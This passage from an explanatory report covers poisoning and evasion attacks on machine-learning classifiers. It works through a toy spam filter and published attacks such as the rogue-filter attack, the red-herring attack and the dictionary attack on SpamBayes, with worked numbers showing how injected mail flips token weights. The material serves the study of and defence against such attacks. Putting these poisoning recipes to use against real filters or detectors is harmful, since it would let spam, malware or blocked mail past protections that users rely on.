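# Poisoning and evasion: how adversaries break the assumption that training data are representative

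## What it means for training data to be representative

Poisoning and evasion are the two main kinds of attack on machine-learning classifiers. A classifier is a function, learned from labelled examples, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email "spam" or "legitimate", or a network connection "normal" or "intrusion". An adversary is a party who gains from the classifier's errors and can influence some of its data. In a poisoning attack, the adversary changes the training data so that training produces a worse classifier. In an evasion attack, the adversary leaves the classifier as it is and changes the inputs it receives in use. The two attacks require different access and different defences, but both break the assumption that the training data are representative of the data the classifier will have to classify.

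### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning starts from a training set of n pairs (x, y), where x describes an input and y is its label, the correct answer for that input. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) illustrates this with a university course. For each of last year's students, the teacher knows the average homework grade (x) and whether the student passed the final exam (y). The teacher can use these pairs to look for a threshold grade above which to predict a pass, and then apply it to this year's students, whose results are still unknown.

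Choosing between thresholds requires a loss function, which measures how bad a wrong answer is. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss over a set of examples is the share the classifier gets wrong. Some uses need a loss that penalizes one kind of mistake more than another. In Seldin's example of a fire alarm, a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade, so the alarm should not treat the two mistakes alike. The zero-one loss is enough for what follows.

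The average loss of a classifier f on the training set is its empirical risk, or training error:

training error of f = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In its textbook form, training selects the classifier with the lowest loss on the training set from a set of candidates. In practice, developers often add a penalty for complicated candidates, and with large neural networks they accept a low value without proving that it is the lowest. Because the training labels are already known, the classifier is needed only for new inputs, and what matters is its expected loss on those. Choosing a classifier by its training loss therefore requires some connection between that loss and the expected loss on new inputs.

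### The assumption and what it licenses

A probability distribution over pairs (x, y) states how often each combination of input and correct label turns up. Let P_T be the distribution from which the training examples come, and P_E the distribution of the inputs, with their correct labels, that the finished classifier must judge. The representative-data assumption then has these parts:

- P_T = P_E. Every kind of input is as common after deployment as it was in the source of the training data.
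- The examples are independent draws. Knowing one of them gives no information about which others will turn up.
- Labels keep their meaning. A mail that would have counted as spam during training still counts as spam afterwards.

The condition on labels already follows from P_T = P_E, because both are distributions over input-label pairs. It is worth stating separately because it can fail while the inputs look the same. After deployment nobody supplies the correct labels, so a change in their meaning can go unnoticed for a long time.

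Statisticians call such data "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. The usual word in the security literature is stationarity, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, define as training and evaluation data coming from the same distribution. They explain that many learning methods rely on stationarity because the evaluation data do not exist yet at training time, and it lets the developer minimise risk on the training set instead.

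The argument for the surrogate has two steps. The first ties the training error to P_T. If a classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its expected loss on each training example is its true error under P_T. Its average loss over n examples has the same expected value and, because the examples are independent, settles close to that value as n grows. The second step replaces P_T with P_E, which is justified only by assuming that they are equal. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, says that without some such assumption "we would be dead in the water".

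Samples that all have the same distribution can still be unrepresentative if they aren't independent. Seldin asks his students to find identically distributed variables whose average never approaches the true mean. One solution is to flip a fair coin once, record the result as 0 or 1, and copy it n times. The average is then always half a unit from the true mean of 0.5, however large n becomes. Similarly, a thousand copies of one spam campaign are closer to one example than to a thousand.

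A classifier also fails the condition "fixed before looking at the data" when it is evaluated on its own training set. Training picks a classifier because it did well on that set, so its training error is an optimistic estimate even when the data are perfectly representative. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the extreme case of a lookup table that stores the label of every training example and has no information about new ones. In Seldin's example, a classifier must predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an odd or an even day. With 200 students and a sample of 100, a table can reach a training error of zero. At most half of all students are in the sample, and the table can only guess for the others, so its expected error on a randomly chosen student is at least 25%.

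### What a held-out test can guarantee

The standard remedy is to keep some labelled examples out of training and measure the error on those. From the point of view of the statistics, the classifier is then fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. This is a general result about averages of independent, bounded random variables, and for n held-out examples it reads:

Pr(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

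Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin of error at 95% confidence. With n = 1,000, ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043, or about 4.3 percentage points. If a classifier gets 50 of the 1,000 examples wrong, its measured error is 5%, and its true error is between 0.7% and 9.3% with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The inequality also gives a wider margin when the developer uses those same 1,000 examples both to choose a classifier and to measure its error. If the developer picks the best of a million candidates this way, the guarantee has to hold for all million at once, and the margin grows from 4.3 points to about 9.4. The increase is surprisingly small because the margin depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, but a sufficiently rich set of candidates, such as all possible lookup tables, makes the bound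 worthless.

Hoeffding's inequality is useful because it requires no knowledge of P_T, so it holds for mail, X-rays and loan applications alike. But the "true error" in it is the error under the distribution that produced the held-out examples. Suppose a classifier gets every input of some rare kind wrong, and that this kind makes up one in 10,000 draws from P_T. Such inputs add a hundredth of a percentage point to the true error, and about nine times out of ten a test set of 1,000 contains none of them. If the deployment inputs are all of that kind, the classifier is wrong every time. The bound still holds, because it applies to the error under P_T and not under P_E. A larger test set from the same source would not have helped much, since it would only have measured the error under P_T more precisely.

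Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Its accuracy can drop dramatically, even though both are in English and people can read both.

### Representative of what?

Outside the mathematics, "representative" has several meanings. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) sorts them using a classification that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller published in 1979. Some people mean a miniature, in which every subgroup has the same share of the sample as of the population. Others mean coverage, in which every relevant subgroup appears in whatever proportion. Others mean that no selective force favoured some members of the population over others. Independent draws from P_E meet this third definition by construction, so they produce an approximate miniature. A sample built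 for coverage can depart from P_E on purpose, for example by including extra members of a small group so that the classifier has enough examples to learn from. It is reasonable to call such a dataset representative, but the error measured on it is not the error to expect in use.

The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. For a deployed classifier, the distribution is normally unknown because the population includes future inputs.

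In *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) deny that there is a true distribution to sample from. They imagine a very favourable credit profile that only three people among millions share, two of whom happened to default. Few people would say that the "true" probability of default for that profile is two thirds. Höltgen and Williamson instead start from a finite population, such as all of a bank's loans over 20 years, and count the ways of drawing a training set from it. They prove that, for a large enough sample and a limited set of candidate classifiers, error on the sample is close to error on the rest of the population for the vast majority of possible draws.

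This objection leaves most of the theory standing, and P_T and P_E remain convenient shorthand. Its practical value is that it forces someone to say which population is meant and how the sample came out of it. Höltgen and Williamson make use of an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, which holds for any sample of n items from a population of N:

size of the gap between sample error and population error = |ρ| · √((N − n)/n) · σ

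Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and being an item the classifier gets wrong, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the population. Suppose there are a million mails, a test sample of 1,000, and a classifier that is wrong on 10% of the million, so that σ is 0.3. The square root is about 31.6. Random sampling typically produces a correlation of around 0.001 by chance, which gives a gap of roughly one percentage point. If difficult mails are slightly less likely to enter the test set, so that the correlation has a magnitude of 0.005, the gap is 4.7 points, which is more than the Hoeffding margin.

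### Accidents and choices

Most departures from the assumption are unintended. A hospital collects data from the patients it has, some people never answer a survey, and a production line drifts as its machines wear. Sometimes the classifier itself causes the change. Seldin mentions predictions of network congestion that become wrong once operators reroute traffic because of them. Accidental shifts can do a lot of damage, but they bear no particular relation to the classifier's weak spots, and newer data will usually fix the problem. Seldin contrasts the weather, which is uncertain but "does not play against the algorithm", with spammers, who change their messages to get past the filter. An adversary looks for the inputs or training examples that cause errors, so a theorem that holds for the vast majority of random draws provides little assurance when the adversary chooses the data. Khan and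 Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, describe poisoning as an attack on the assumption that training data are trustworthy and representative.

### A small spam filter

A made-up spam filter illustrates the assumption. Its owner trains it on 500 spam mails and 500 legitimate ones. For each token (a word, or a string of characters treated as one), the training program counts how many mails of each class contain it, then adds one to each count. The token's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. Adding one keeps the weight finite when a token never occurs in one of the classes.

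| Token | Spam mails containing it | Legitimate mails containing it | Ratio after adding one | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watch | 199 of 500 | 19 of 500 | 200 / 20 = 10 | +2.30 |
| meeting | 4 of 500 | 99 of 500 | 5 / 100 = 0.05 | −3.00 |

The filter adds up the weights of the tokens present in an email and blocks the email if the sum is greater than zero. An email with "watch" but not "meeting" scores +2.30, so the filter blocks it. An email with "meeting" but not "watch" scores −3.00 and goes through, as does an email with neither, which scores zero. The score does not depend on absent tokens or on class priors, meaning how common spam is overall.

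This is a simplified version of naive Bayes, which treats each token as a separate piece of evidence. It sets its weights by counting rather than by searching for the lowest training error, but it still depends on representative data. With only two tokens it is a poor filter, because it would let through the 301 of 500 training spams that do not contain "watch". A working filter does the same sum over thousands of tokens.

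The owner chose the equal split between the classes, but few mailboxes are exactly half spam, so P_T and P_E differ from the start. This difference doesn't affect the weights, which depend only on frequencies within each class, but it does change the overall error rate. A filter that misses 60% of spam and blocks 2% of legitimate mail is wrong on 31% of a test set that is half spam, but on only 7.8% of a mailbox that is 10% spam.

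Unrepresentative data can also distort the weights themselves. If the 199 spams with "watch" were all copies from a single campaign, the +2.30 would be based on close to one independent observation and might mean little once the campaign ended. The weight could also become outdated. If the owner took a job with a watch dealer, "watch" might start appearing in 199 of every 500 legitimate emails as well. The token would then carry no information and its weight should be zero, but the filter would keep adding 2.30 and block customers' orders. Recounting on recent mail would fix this, because the customers aren't trying to influence what the filter learns.

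## Why an adversary breaks the assumption

Unlike the watch dealer's customers, a spammer who sells watches has a stake in what the filter learns, because each blocked message could have led to a sale. A developer who picks the classifier with the lowest training error implicitly assumes that everyone who supplies data is either cooperative, like a colleague who labels mail carefully, or indifferent to what the filter learns. Security analysts assume instead that anyone who can gain by supplying misleading data will try to do so.

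The developer's and the analyst's assumptions are easy to confuse because both are about cooperation. Developers usually leave theirs unstated, and it is false whenever there is an adversary, whereas analysts state theirs explicitly, and it predicts poisoning and evasion.

The computer scientist David Evans links poisoning and evasion to the assumption that training data are representative in a series of talks. Evans (2016), in *Classifiers Under Attack*, showed a diagram running from labelled training data to a deployed classifier, captioned "Assumption: Training Data is Representative". Evans (2017), in a talk of the same title, kept the caption and announced evasion as its focus. Evans (2018), in *Lessons from the Last 3000 Years of Adversarial Examples*, put the heading "Adversaries Don't Cooperate" over the same assumption, with poisoning on one slide and evasion on the next. Evans (2019),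 in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, presented both again. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, also starts by observing that most machine-learning work has traditionally assumed i.i.d. data.

### The argument and some hard cases

The argument that an adversary will break the assumption has four premises:

1. The error measured before deployment is a reliable guide to the error in use only if P_T = P_E.
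2. Some of the data come from people with a stake in the classifier's output.
3. Those people gain when the classifier makes certain errors.
4. They can change the data they supply, they know enough to tell which changes would help them, and the gain is worth the trouble.

If all four premises hold, P_T and P_E will differ in a way that somebody expects to benefit from. Premises 2, 3 and 4 can each fail, and the cases where one does help show what counts as an attack.

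If a virus author keeps releasing the same kind of file without adapting, P_T = P_E can hold even though every malicious file comes from an adversary, and the error on held-out files is then a fair estimate. Evans's first two talks show how much this estimate depends on the adversary not adapting. They describe tests of two classifiers that detect malicious PDF files, PDFrate (in an open-source reimplementation) and Hidost. On ordinary test data, PDFrate missed no malicious files and Hidost missed 0.56%. Evans and two colleagues then simulated an attacker who randomly alters a malicious file, runs each variant in an isolated copy of Adobe Reader to check that it still does its damage, and builds on the variants that look least suspicious to the classifier. Starting from 500 malicious files, their program found an evasive variant of every one, so the miss rate of both classifiers rose to 100%.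 Evans reported that this took less than a week on one desktop computer. The classifiers were unchanged, and the only difference was that premise 4 had become true. However, the simulated attacker could see the classifier's score for each variant, which many real attackers cannot.

Adversaries supply some of a spam filter's training data, usually without doing harm. Spammers wrote all 500 spam mails in the small filter's training set, but they wrote them to sell things. The owner labelled the mails correctly, and the filter could not have learned without them. Such data become poison only when the adversary writes them to influence the training.

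Correct labels do not rule this out. Barreno and colleagues (2010) describe a "rogue filter" attack in which the adversary sends spam that also contains many words from ordinary correspondence. The owner correctly labels these messages as spam, and the filter learns to associate the ordinary words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail. The training set now misrepresents how often those words occur in the spam that the owner needs to stop.

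Random label noise also makes the training data unrepresentative, but premise 3 fails because nobody gains from the errors. Suppose that a tired assistant flips each training label with probability η, whatever the mail contains. A classifier's correct answer then looks wrong with probability η, and its wrong answer looks wrong with probability 1 − η, so:

apparent error = η + (1 − 2η) · true error

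With η = 5%, a classifier whose true error is 2% appears to have an error of 6.8%, and one whose true error is 10% appears to have 14%. Both figures are too high, but the better classifier still looks better. With enough data, training will choose it for any η below one half.

An adversary with the same share of the data can do much more damage, because they decide where the errors go. Suppose the training set has 2,000 genuine mails, of which 100 are of some unusual kind, such as mail with encrypted attachments. The adversary adds 100 more of that kind, all with the opposite label, which make up 4.8% of the resulting 2,100 examples. Mail of that kind is now split evenly between the two labels, so the data contain no information about which is right. If training produces a classifier that gives such mail the wrong label, it will be wrong on 5% of genuine mail. A larger dataset in the same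 proportions would not help.

This is an instance of a result that Kearns and Li published in 1993. As Barreno and colleagues summarise it, an adversary with free control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reliably reaching an error of ε if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For ε = 5%, the right-hand side is 4.8%. This is a worst-case result because the adversary can choose labels as well as inputs. Someone who only sends mail to a carefully labelled corpus cannot choose the labels.

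Premise 3 is less clear-cut when people try to improve their own scores. A loan applicant wants the loan whether or not granting it would be a mistake. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a "Jury" that publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" who sees it and may then change their attributes at a cost. The Jury wants to classify contestants by their original attributes. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a score of at least 600, each extra point costs an applicant one unit of effort, and a loan is worth 50 units. If the bank sets the cutoff at 600, everyone from 550 upwards will reach it. If it sets the cutoff at 650, reaching it is worth the effort only for people who start at 600 or above, so the decisions are correct again. But a qualified applicant at 600 then has to spend 50 units of effort to look like someone at 650.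 Hardt and colleagues give efficient, near-optimal algorithms for a natural class of cost functions, and prove that finding even a good approximation is NP-hard for general cost functions.

Under the bank's higher cutoff, qualified applicants manipulate their scores to get a correct decision, so they are not adversaries in the sense used here. Applicants between 550 and 599 who exploit the lower cutoff are adversaries, at least by this definition. Because the model judges people on their original attributes, it leaves out cases where changing the input also changes the correct label. An advertisement for watches is still spam after its author adds a few polite words, but an applicant who pays off a debt to raise the score may really have become a better borrower.

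### Who moves when

Barreno and colleagues describe the two attacks as games between a defender and an attacker. They call evasion the exploratory game and poisoning the causative game. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which turns a training set X into a classifier f. The attacker chooses one or two procedures for producing data. A_T generates the training distribution and A_E generates the deployment distribution.

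| Step | Exploratory game (evasion) | Causative game (poisoning) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The defender chooses H | The defender chooses H |
| 2 | The attacker chooses A_E | The attacker chooses A_T and A_E |
| 3 | P_T is fixed independently of the attacker | A_T produces P_T |
| 4 | A random draw from P_T gives X, and training gives f = H(X) | The same |
| 5 | A_E takes X and f and produces P_E | The same |
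| 6 | A random draw from P_E gives the deployment inputs, and the players add up the cost of f's decisions on them | The same |

The attacker commits to A_E at step 2, before training, but A_E is a rule for responding to whatever classifier emerges, and the attacker applies it only at step 5. An evader can therefore still act after seeing the classifier. In the small spam filter, an evader who knows the weights can see that a watch advertisement scores +2.30 and that adding the word "meeting" lowers the score to −0.70. Full knowledge of X and f is the extreme case. An attacker may know only part of the training set, or only the type of classifier, and may have to learn the rest by sending test messages and watching which ones arrive. Barreno and colleagues call this probing.

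A_T has to operate at step 3, before there is a classifier to inspect, so a poisoner must predict what H will do with the data. This is easier for someone who knows the training algorithm. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows it, because they think this is accurate in most cases and would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one. But a poisoner gets some influence over f itself, while an evader can only exploit the weaknesses f already has.

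The "red herring" attack shows why the poisoner in this game needs both procedures. Newsome and colleagues devised it in 2006 against Polygraph, a program that learns to recognise computer worms from examples. The attacker uses A_T to add a meaningless feature to every worm that the defender is likely to collect for training. Because all these worms share the feature, Polygraph makes it a condition for raising an alarm. The attacker then uses A_E to release worms without the feature, and Polygraph fails to detect them.

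In other attacks, the poisoner does not alter the deployment data. The victims of the rogue filter are people sending ordinary mail, so A_E can choose as P_E the distribution that would have arisen anyway.

The notation also makes most attackers look more powerful than they are, because it represents them as producing entire distributions. A spammer writes the spam but does not control the legitimate mail. An attacker's control over training data can range from freely choosing a fraction of the examples to slightly biasing how the defender collects them. If the attacker supplies a fraction β of the training examples, P_T is a mixture of the natural distribution, with weight 1 − β, and the attacker's distribution, with weight β.

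Many systems retrain on recent data, so a message that evades the filter on Monday may be part of the training set on Tuesday. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that a classifier that trains continuously can follow slow changes in its inputs, so it needs only a weaker form of the stationarity assumption. But continuous training also gives the adversary an ongoing chance to influence those changes, and they warned that a gradual attack may be hard to detect.

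### Three axes and eight kinds of attack

Poisoning and evasion attacks both existed before there was a common vocabulary for them. In 2002 Tan and colleagues evaded an intrusion detector that checks short runs of system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) against runs seen in normal operation. They rewrote two known exploits to achieve the same ends with different calls, so that the shortest abnormal run was longer than the window the detector examined. In 2004 and 2005 two groups got spam past statistical filters by adding words typical of legitimate mail. Kearns and Li had analysed malicious training data in theory in 1993, but *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first practical poisoning attacks to 2006, against worm detection, and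 2008, against spam filtering.

Barreno and colleagues sorted this literature along three axes in 2006 and revised the definitions in 2010. In the revised version, the influence axis separates causative attacks, which affect training, from exploratory attacks, which do not. The security violation axis describes the harm. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the classifier (a false negative), and an availability attack denies people normal use of the system, usually through false positives. The attacker's motive tends to differ between the two. A virus author wants a virus to get through, while an unscrupulous merchant might want a security system to block a competitor's customers. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which can use any input from a broad class. Specificity is a continuous scale, but treating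 each axis as having two values gives eight kinds of attack. The table gives the spam-filter examples from the 2010 paper.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to pass one planned spam | Train the filter to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any one of many variants of a spam | Train the filter to block much of the legitimate mail |
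| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one person's inbox with replies |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam gets through most easily | Flood the inboxes of any of several people |

In the causative integrity example, which Barreno and colleagues call "the spam foretold", the spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages saying "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that only checks which words are present cannot tell them apart. If the filter retrains on the harmless version as legitimate mail before the campaign starts, it is more likely to let the pitch through. The attack fails if retraining comes too late, and it is harder for products whose names are strong signs of spam.

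The flooded inbox is a weaker example because the filter makes no mistake. The attacker sends spam with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim receives the bounced messages, holiday notices and angry replies, which are not spam. Barreno and colleagues acknowledge that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component of a system are uncommon, and suspect that an attacker with no influence over training has easier ways to disable a service. They also suggest an attack that does exploit the classifier. Some spam filters analyse images, which is slow, so an attacker could delay everyone's mail by sending many pictures.

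In the game, the influence axis determines who makes which moves. The other two axes determine the cost function used in step 6. An integrity attack assigns high costs to false negatives, and an availability attack assigns them to false positives. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs.

### How the names have changed

Barreno and colleagues changed the meaning of some of the older terms between the two papers. In 2006 they defined an exploratory attack as one that discovers information by probing the classifier or analysing it offline. By 2010 they used the term for an attack that exploits misclassifications without affecting training, which is much closer to evasion. An availability attack originally meant causing so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable, and the emphasis on false positives came later.

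Others have proposed simpler pairs of terms. Kegelmeyer (2023) uses "subvert" for changes to the training data and "evade" for changes to the test data. The NIST taxonomy uses "poisoning" and "evasion", which are now the usual words, but it doesn't define every term as Barreno and colleagues did.

| Barreno and colleagues (2010) | NIST (2025) |
|---|---|
| Causative | Training-time attacks, meaning poisoning of the data or of the model itself |
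| Exploratory | Deployment-time attacks, which include evasion and attacks on privacy |
| Integrity: false negatives | Integrity violation: predictions that serve the attacker's objective |
| Availability: usually false positives | Availability breakdown: other users lose timely and reliable access |
| Targeted or indiscriminate | No separate axis, but names such as "targeted poisoning" express it |
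| No equivalent among the axes | Privacy compromise: the system leaks its training data or details of the model |

NIST defines poisoning more broadly than this report does. Its definition includes attacks that alter a model's parameters directly or tamper with the learning algorithm's code, without changing any training examples. Such an attack can ruin a classifier even if its training data are representative. NIST's definition of availability is also broad enough to include "energy-latency" attacks, which increase a system's energy use or response time and are similar to the slow image filter.

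Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by how much the adversary knows. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attacks are anything in between. The classification also lists the adversary's capabilities separately from its goals. One capability, "label limit", describes whether the adversary can choose the labels of poisoned examples or only their content, the difference that mattered in the comparison with Kearns and Li.

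NIST states that backdoor attacks, in which poisoning plants a behaviour that a chosen pattern later triggers, are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and deployment data. In the causative game, by contrast, the attacker always chooses both A_T and A_E. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because NIST counts only attackers who must alter deployment inputs, and many poisoners can leave those inputs unchanged. But "only" seems too strong given the red herring attack, where the attacker must also control two sets of worms and make sure that the later ones lack the feature that the earlier ones had.

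### The same methods with a helpful aim

The argument from non-cooperation implies that whether a mismatch between P_T and P_E is harmful depends on the interest behind it. Some people deliberately create such a mismatch to help.

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training data for a learner when the teacher already knows the right answer. Suppose that in the course where a homework grade from 0 to 100 predicts whether a student passes, the true threshold is 62. The learning procedure puts its threshold halfway between the highest failing grade and the lowest passing grade in the data. If grades are spread evenly, it takes about 100 randomly chosen students to bring the average gap between those two grades down to two points. A teacher who knows the threshold can get the procedure to exactly 62 with a very unrepresentative sample of only two students, one who failed with 61 and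 one who passed with 63.

An adversary who would like the threshold to be 30 can use the same trick, with a fail at 29 and a false pass at 31. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, treat poisoning in general as machine teaching with a harmful target. In simplified form, both the teacher and the poisoner look for the training set D that minimises

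distance(classifier trained on D, desired classifier) + effort of producing D

and they differ only in which classifier they desire. The problem has two levels, since evaluating any candidate D means working out what the learner would do with it. Mei and Zhu show how to solve it efficiently for several standard learners, including logistic regression.

The techniques behind evasion can also help a classifier. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2021) consider situations in which the same party controls both the classifier and the objects it has to recognise. They design patterns that make those objects easier to identify, such as one that a drone operator can print on the landing pad. Like many evasion attacks, their search uses information about how the loss responds to small changes in the input, but it looks for changes that decrease the loss instead of increasing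 it. Both methods work because image classifiers are so sensitive to small changes.

In practice, a helper has an easier job than an adversary. The owner of a landing pad can make it as garish as they like, and a teacher can explain why the examples are so odd. A spammer's altered message still has to sell watches, and a poisoner usually has to keep whoever maintains the training set from noticing the altered examples. Both the helper and the adversary depend on knowing how the learner works. If the procedure in the grading example put its threshold at the lowest passing grade instead of halfway, it would learn a threshold of 63 from the helpful pair and 31 from the harmful pair.

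## Poisoning: changing what the classifier learns from

Poisoning changes P_T, and therefore the classifier, so an attacker can use it to cause errors on inputs they cannot alter. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, which rules out evasion, but can add to the filter's training data by sending mail to people inside the organisation that uses the filter.

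### What poisoners want and what they can change

Some poisoners want to reduce a classifier's overall accuracy, for example so that the owner of a spam filter switches it off. In a targeted attack, the poisoner wants the classifier to misclassify one chosen input and behave normally on all others. A spammer may also want a whole class of bad inputs to get through, such as every variant of a planned message. A backdoor lets through only the inputs that carry a trigger pattern.

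If there are more than two classes, the attacker may also care which wrong answer the classifier gives. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call an attack error-specific if it must produce a particular wrong class and error-generic if any wrong class will do. An attacker who wants cars to drive past a stop sign might need the classifier to read it as a speed limit sign, while a vandal might accept any mistake.

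General damage is the easiest of these aims for a victim to notice, because it shows up in any ordinary accuracy test. Cinà and colleagues point out that it would not work for a malicious contractor training a customer's model, since the customer would check the model's accuracy and reject it. A wrong answer on one chosen input is much harder to notice. Even if a test set of 1,000 included that input, the measured error would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point.

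What an attacker can achieve also depends on their access to the training data. Adding examples takes the least access, since anyone can send an email or put a picture on a website that a data collector might visit. Altering examples already in the training set usually means breaking into a database, so Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider it less realistic. It makes more sense for people who alter their own data before release so that nobody can train a useful model on them. Lu and colleagues mention that work on these "unlearnable examples" has been criticized for providing "a false sense of security".

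An attacker who can only set labels can still mislabel existing examples, which is called label flipping. Attackers who can't set labels need clean-label poisoning, in which every inserted example has a label that a human would accept.

### Poisoning the small spam filter

An attacker who can only add mail can neutralise or reverse either of the small spam filter's two weights. To make the filter block legitimate mail about meetings, the attacker sends 150 advertisements that contain "meeting" but not "watch". The owner correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter. The number of spam mails with "meeting" rises from 4 to 154, and the total number of spam mails rises from 500 to 650.

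To get watch advertisements through, the attacker instead has to get 300 harmless mails that mention a watch into the training set as legitimate mail. The number of legitimate mails with "watch" then rises from 19 to 319, out of a new total of 800. As before, the training program adds one to each count.

| Token | Poison | Frequency in spam | Frequency in legitimate mail | Old weight | New weight |
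|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 150 mails labelled spam | 155 / 650 = 0.238 | 100 / 500 = 0.200 | −3.00 | ln 1.19 = +0.18 |
| watch | 300 mails labelled legitimate | 200 / 500 = 0.400 | 320 / 800 = 0.400 | +2.30 | ln 1 = 0 |

Each poisoned mail also adds to its class total, so the attacker gains less from each additional one. If the 150 advertisements had raised the count for "meeting" without enlarging the spam class, the new weight would have been ln 1.55, or +0.44. The weight of "meeting" becomes positive with the 119th mail, but no number of mails can push it above ln 5, or +1.61, because the word can at most occur in all of the spam and it occurs in a fifth of the legitimate mail. For "watch", 300 mails bring the weight to exactly zero, which is enough because the filter only blocks mails that score above zero. One more mail makes the weight slightly negative.

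With the new weights, any mail that contains "meeting" scores at least +0.18, and the filter blocks it. The word appeared in 99 of the owner's 500 legitimate training mails, so the filter will now block about a fifth of legitimate mail because of it alone.

The owner would probably not discover this by testing the filter on mail from the same mailbox. The old and poisoned filters differ only on mails that contain "meeting", which the old filter lets through and the poisoned one blocks. On the 1,150 mails in the contaminated set, the old filter makes 154 errors and the poisoned filter makes 99, so the poisoned filter looks better. On the 1,000 genuine mails, the old filter makes 4 errors and the poisoned filter still makes 99. Testing on held-out mails does not help if they contain the same share of poison.

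Both attacks require a lot of mail. The advertisements make up 13% of the enlarged training set, and the harmless messages make up 23%. The attack on "watch" is also harder to arrange, because somebody has to accept 300 odd messages about watches as legitimate, whereas the owner will readily label an advertisement as spam.

### Ten messages against SpamBayes

A filter with a realistic vocabulary can be much easier to poison. Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter, using training sets sampled from a public collection of 92,189 emails. Their "dictionary attack" is a rogue filter attack that aims to do general damage with spam containing a huge number of different words. One version used the word list of the spelling checker Aspell, and another used the 90,000 most common tokens from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The ideal version, which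 no real attacker could send, contains every possible token.

SpamBayes sorts mail into legitimate, spam and "unsure". The table shows its decisions when about ten of the roughly 1,000 training mails (1%) were attack messages.

| Attack | Legitimate mail classified correctly | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail marked spam | Spam classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
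| Aspell word list | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The Usenet list does more damage than the dictionary because it includes slang and common misspellings, which also occur in ordinary correspondence. The poisoned filters catch more spam than the clean one (last column), so an owner who looked only at how much spam reached the inbox would conclude that the filter had improved.

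Ten dictionary messages would have raised the weight of "meeting" in the small filter from −3.00 to −1.92, which is still negative. But common words like "meeting" are the hardest for an attacker to shift. Suppose a rarer token had appeared in one of the 500 legitimate mails and in none of the spam. Its weight would be ln(1/2), or −0.69, and the same ten messages would raise it to +1.68. An ordinary email usually contains several such words. SpamBayes combines its tokens with a different formula, but the same effect probably explains a good part of the damage.

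Barreno and colleagues also tested a "focused attack", which aims to block one chosen email. The attacker guesses some of the words the email will contain and sends spam that includes them. In tests on 35 target emails, again with 1% contamination, the filter still accepted an average of 78% as legitimate when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words. This fell to 30% with three tenths of the words and 5.8% with half. With nine tenths or more, the filter accepted none of the targets as legitimate. The attack can work with partial knowledge because it makes the guessed words much more suspicious and the missed words only slightly less suspicious.

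### The attacker's optimisation problem

It takes no calculation to see that a dictionary attack should include as many words as possible. If the inputs are images, it is much less obvious which examples would do the most harm, and the attacker has to search for them. Treating poisoning as machine teaching with a harmful target, as Mei and Zhu did, already gives this search two levels. For general damage, Lu and colleagues write it as:

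choose D_p to maximise L(V, w*)

where w* is the w that minimises L(D ∪ D_p, w)

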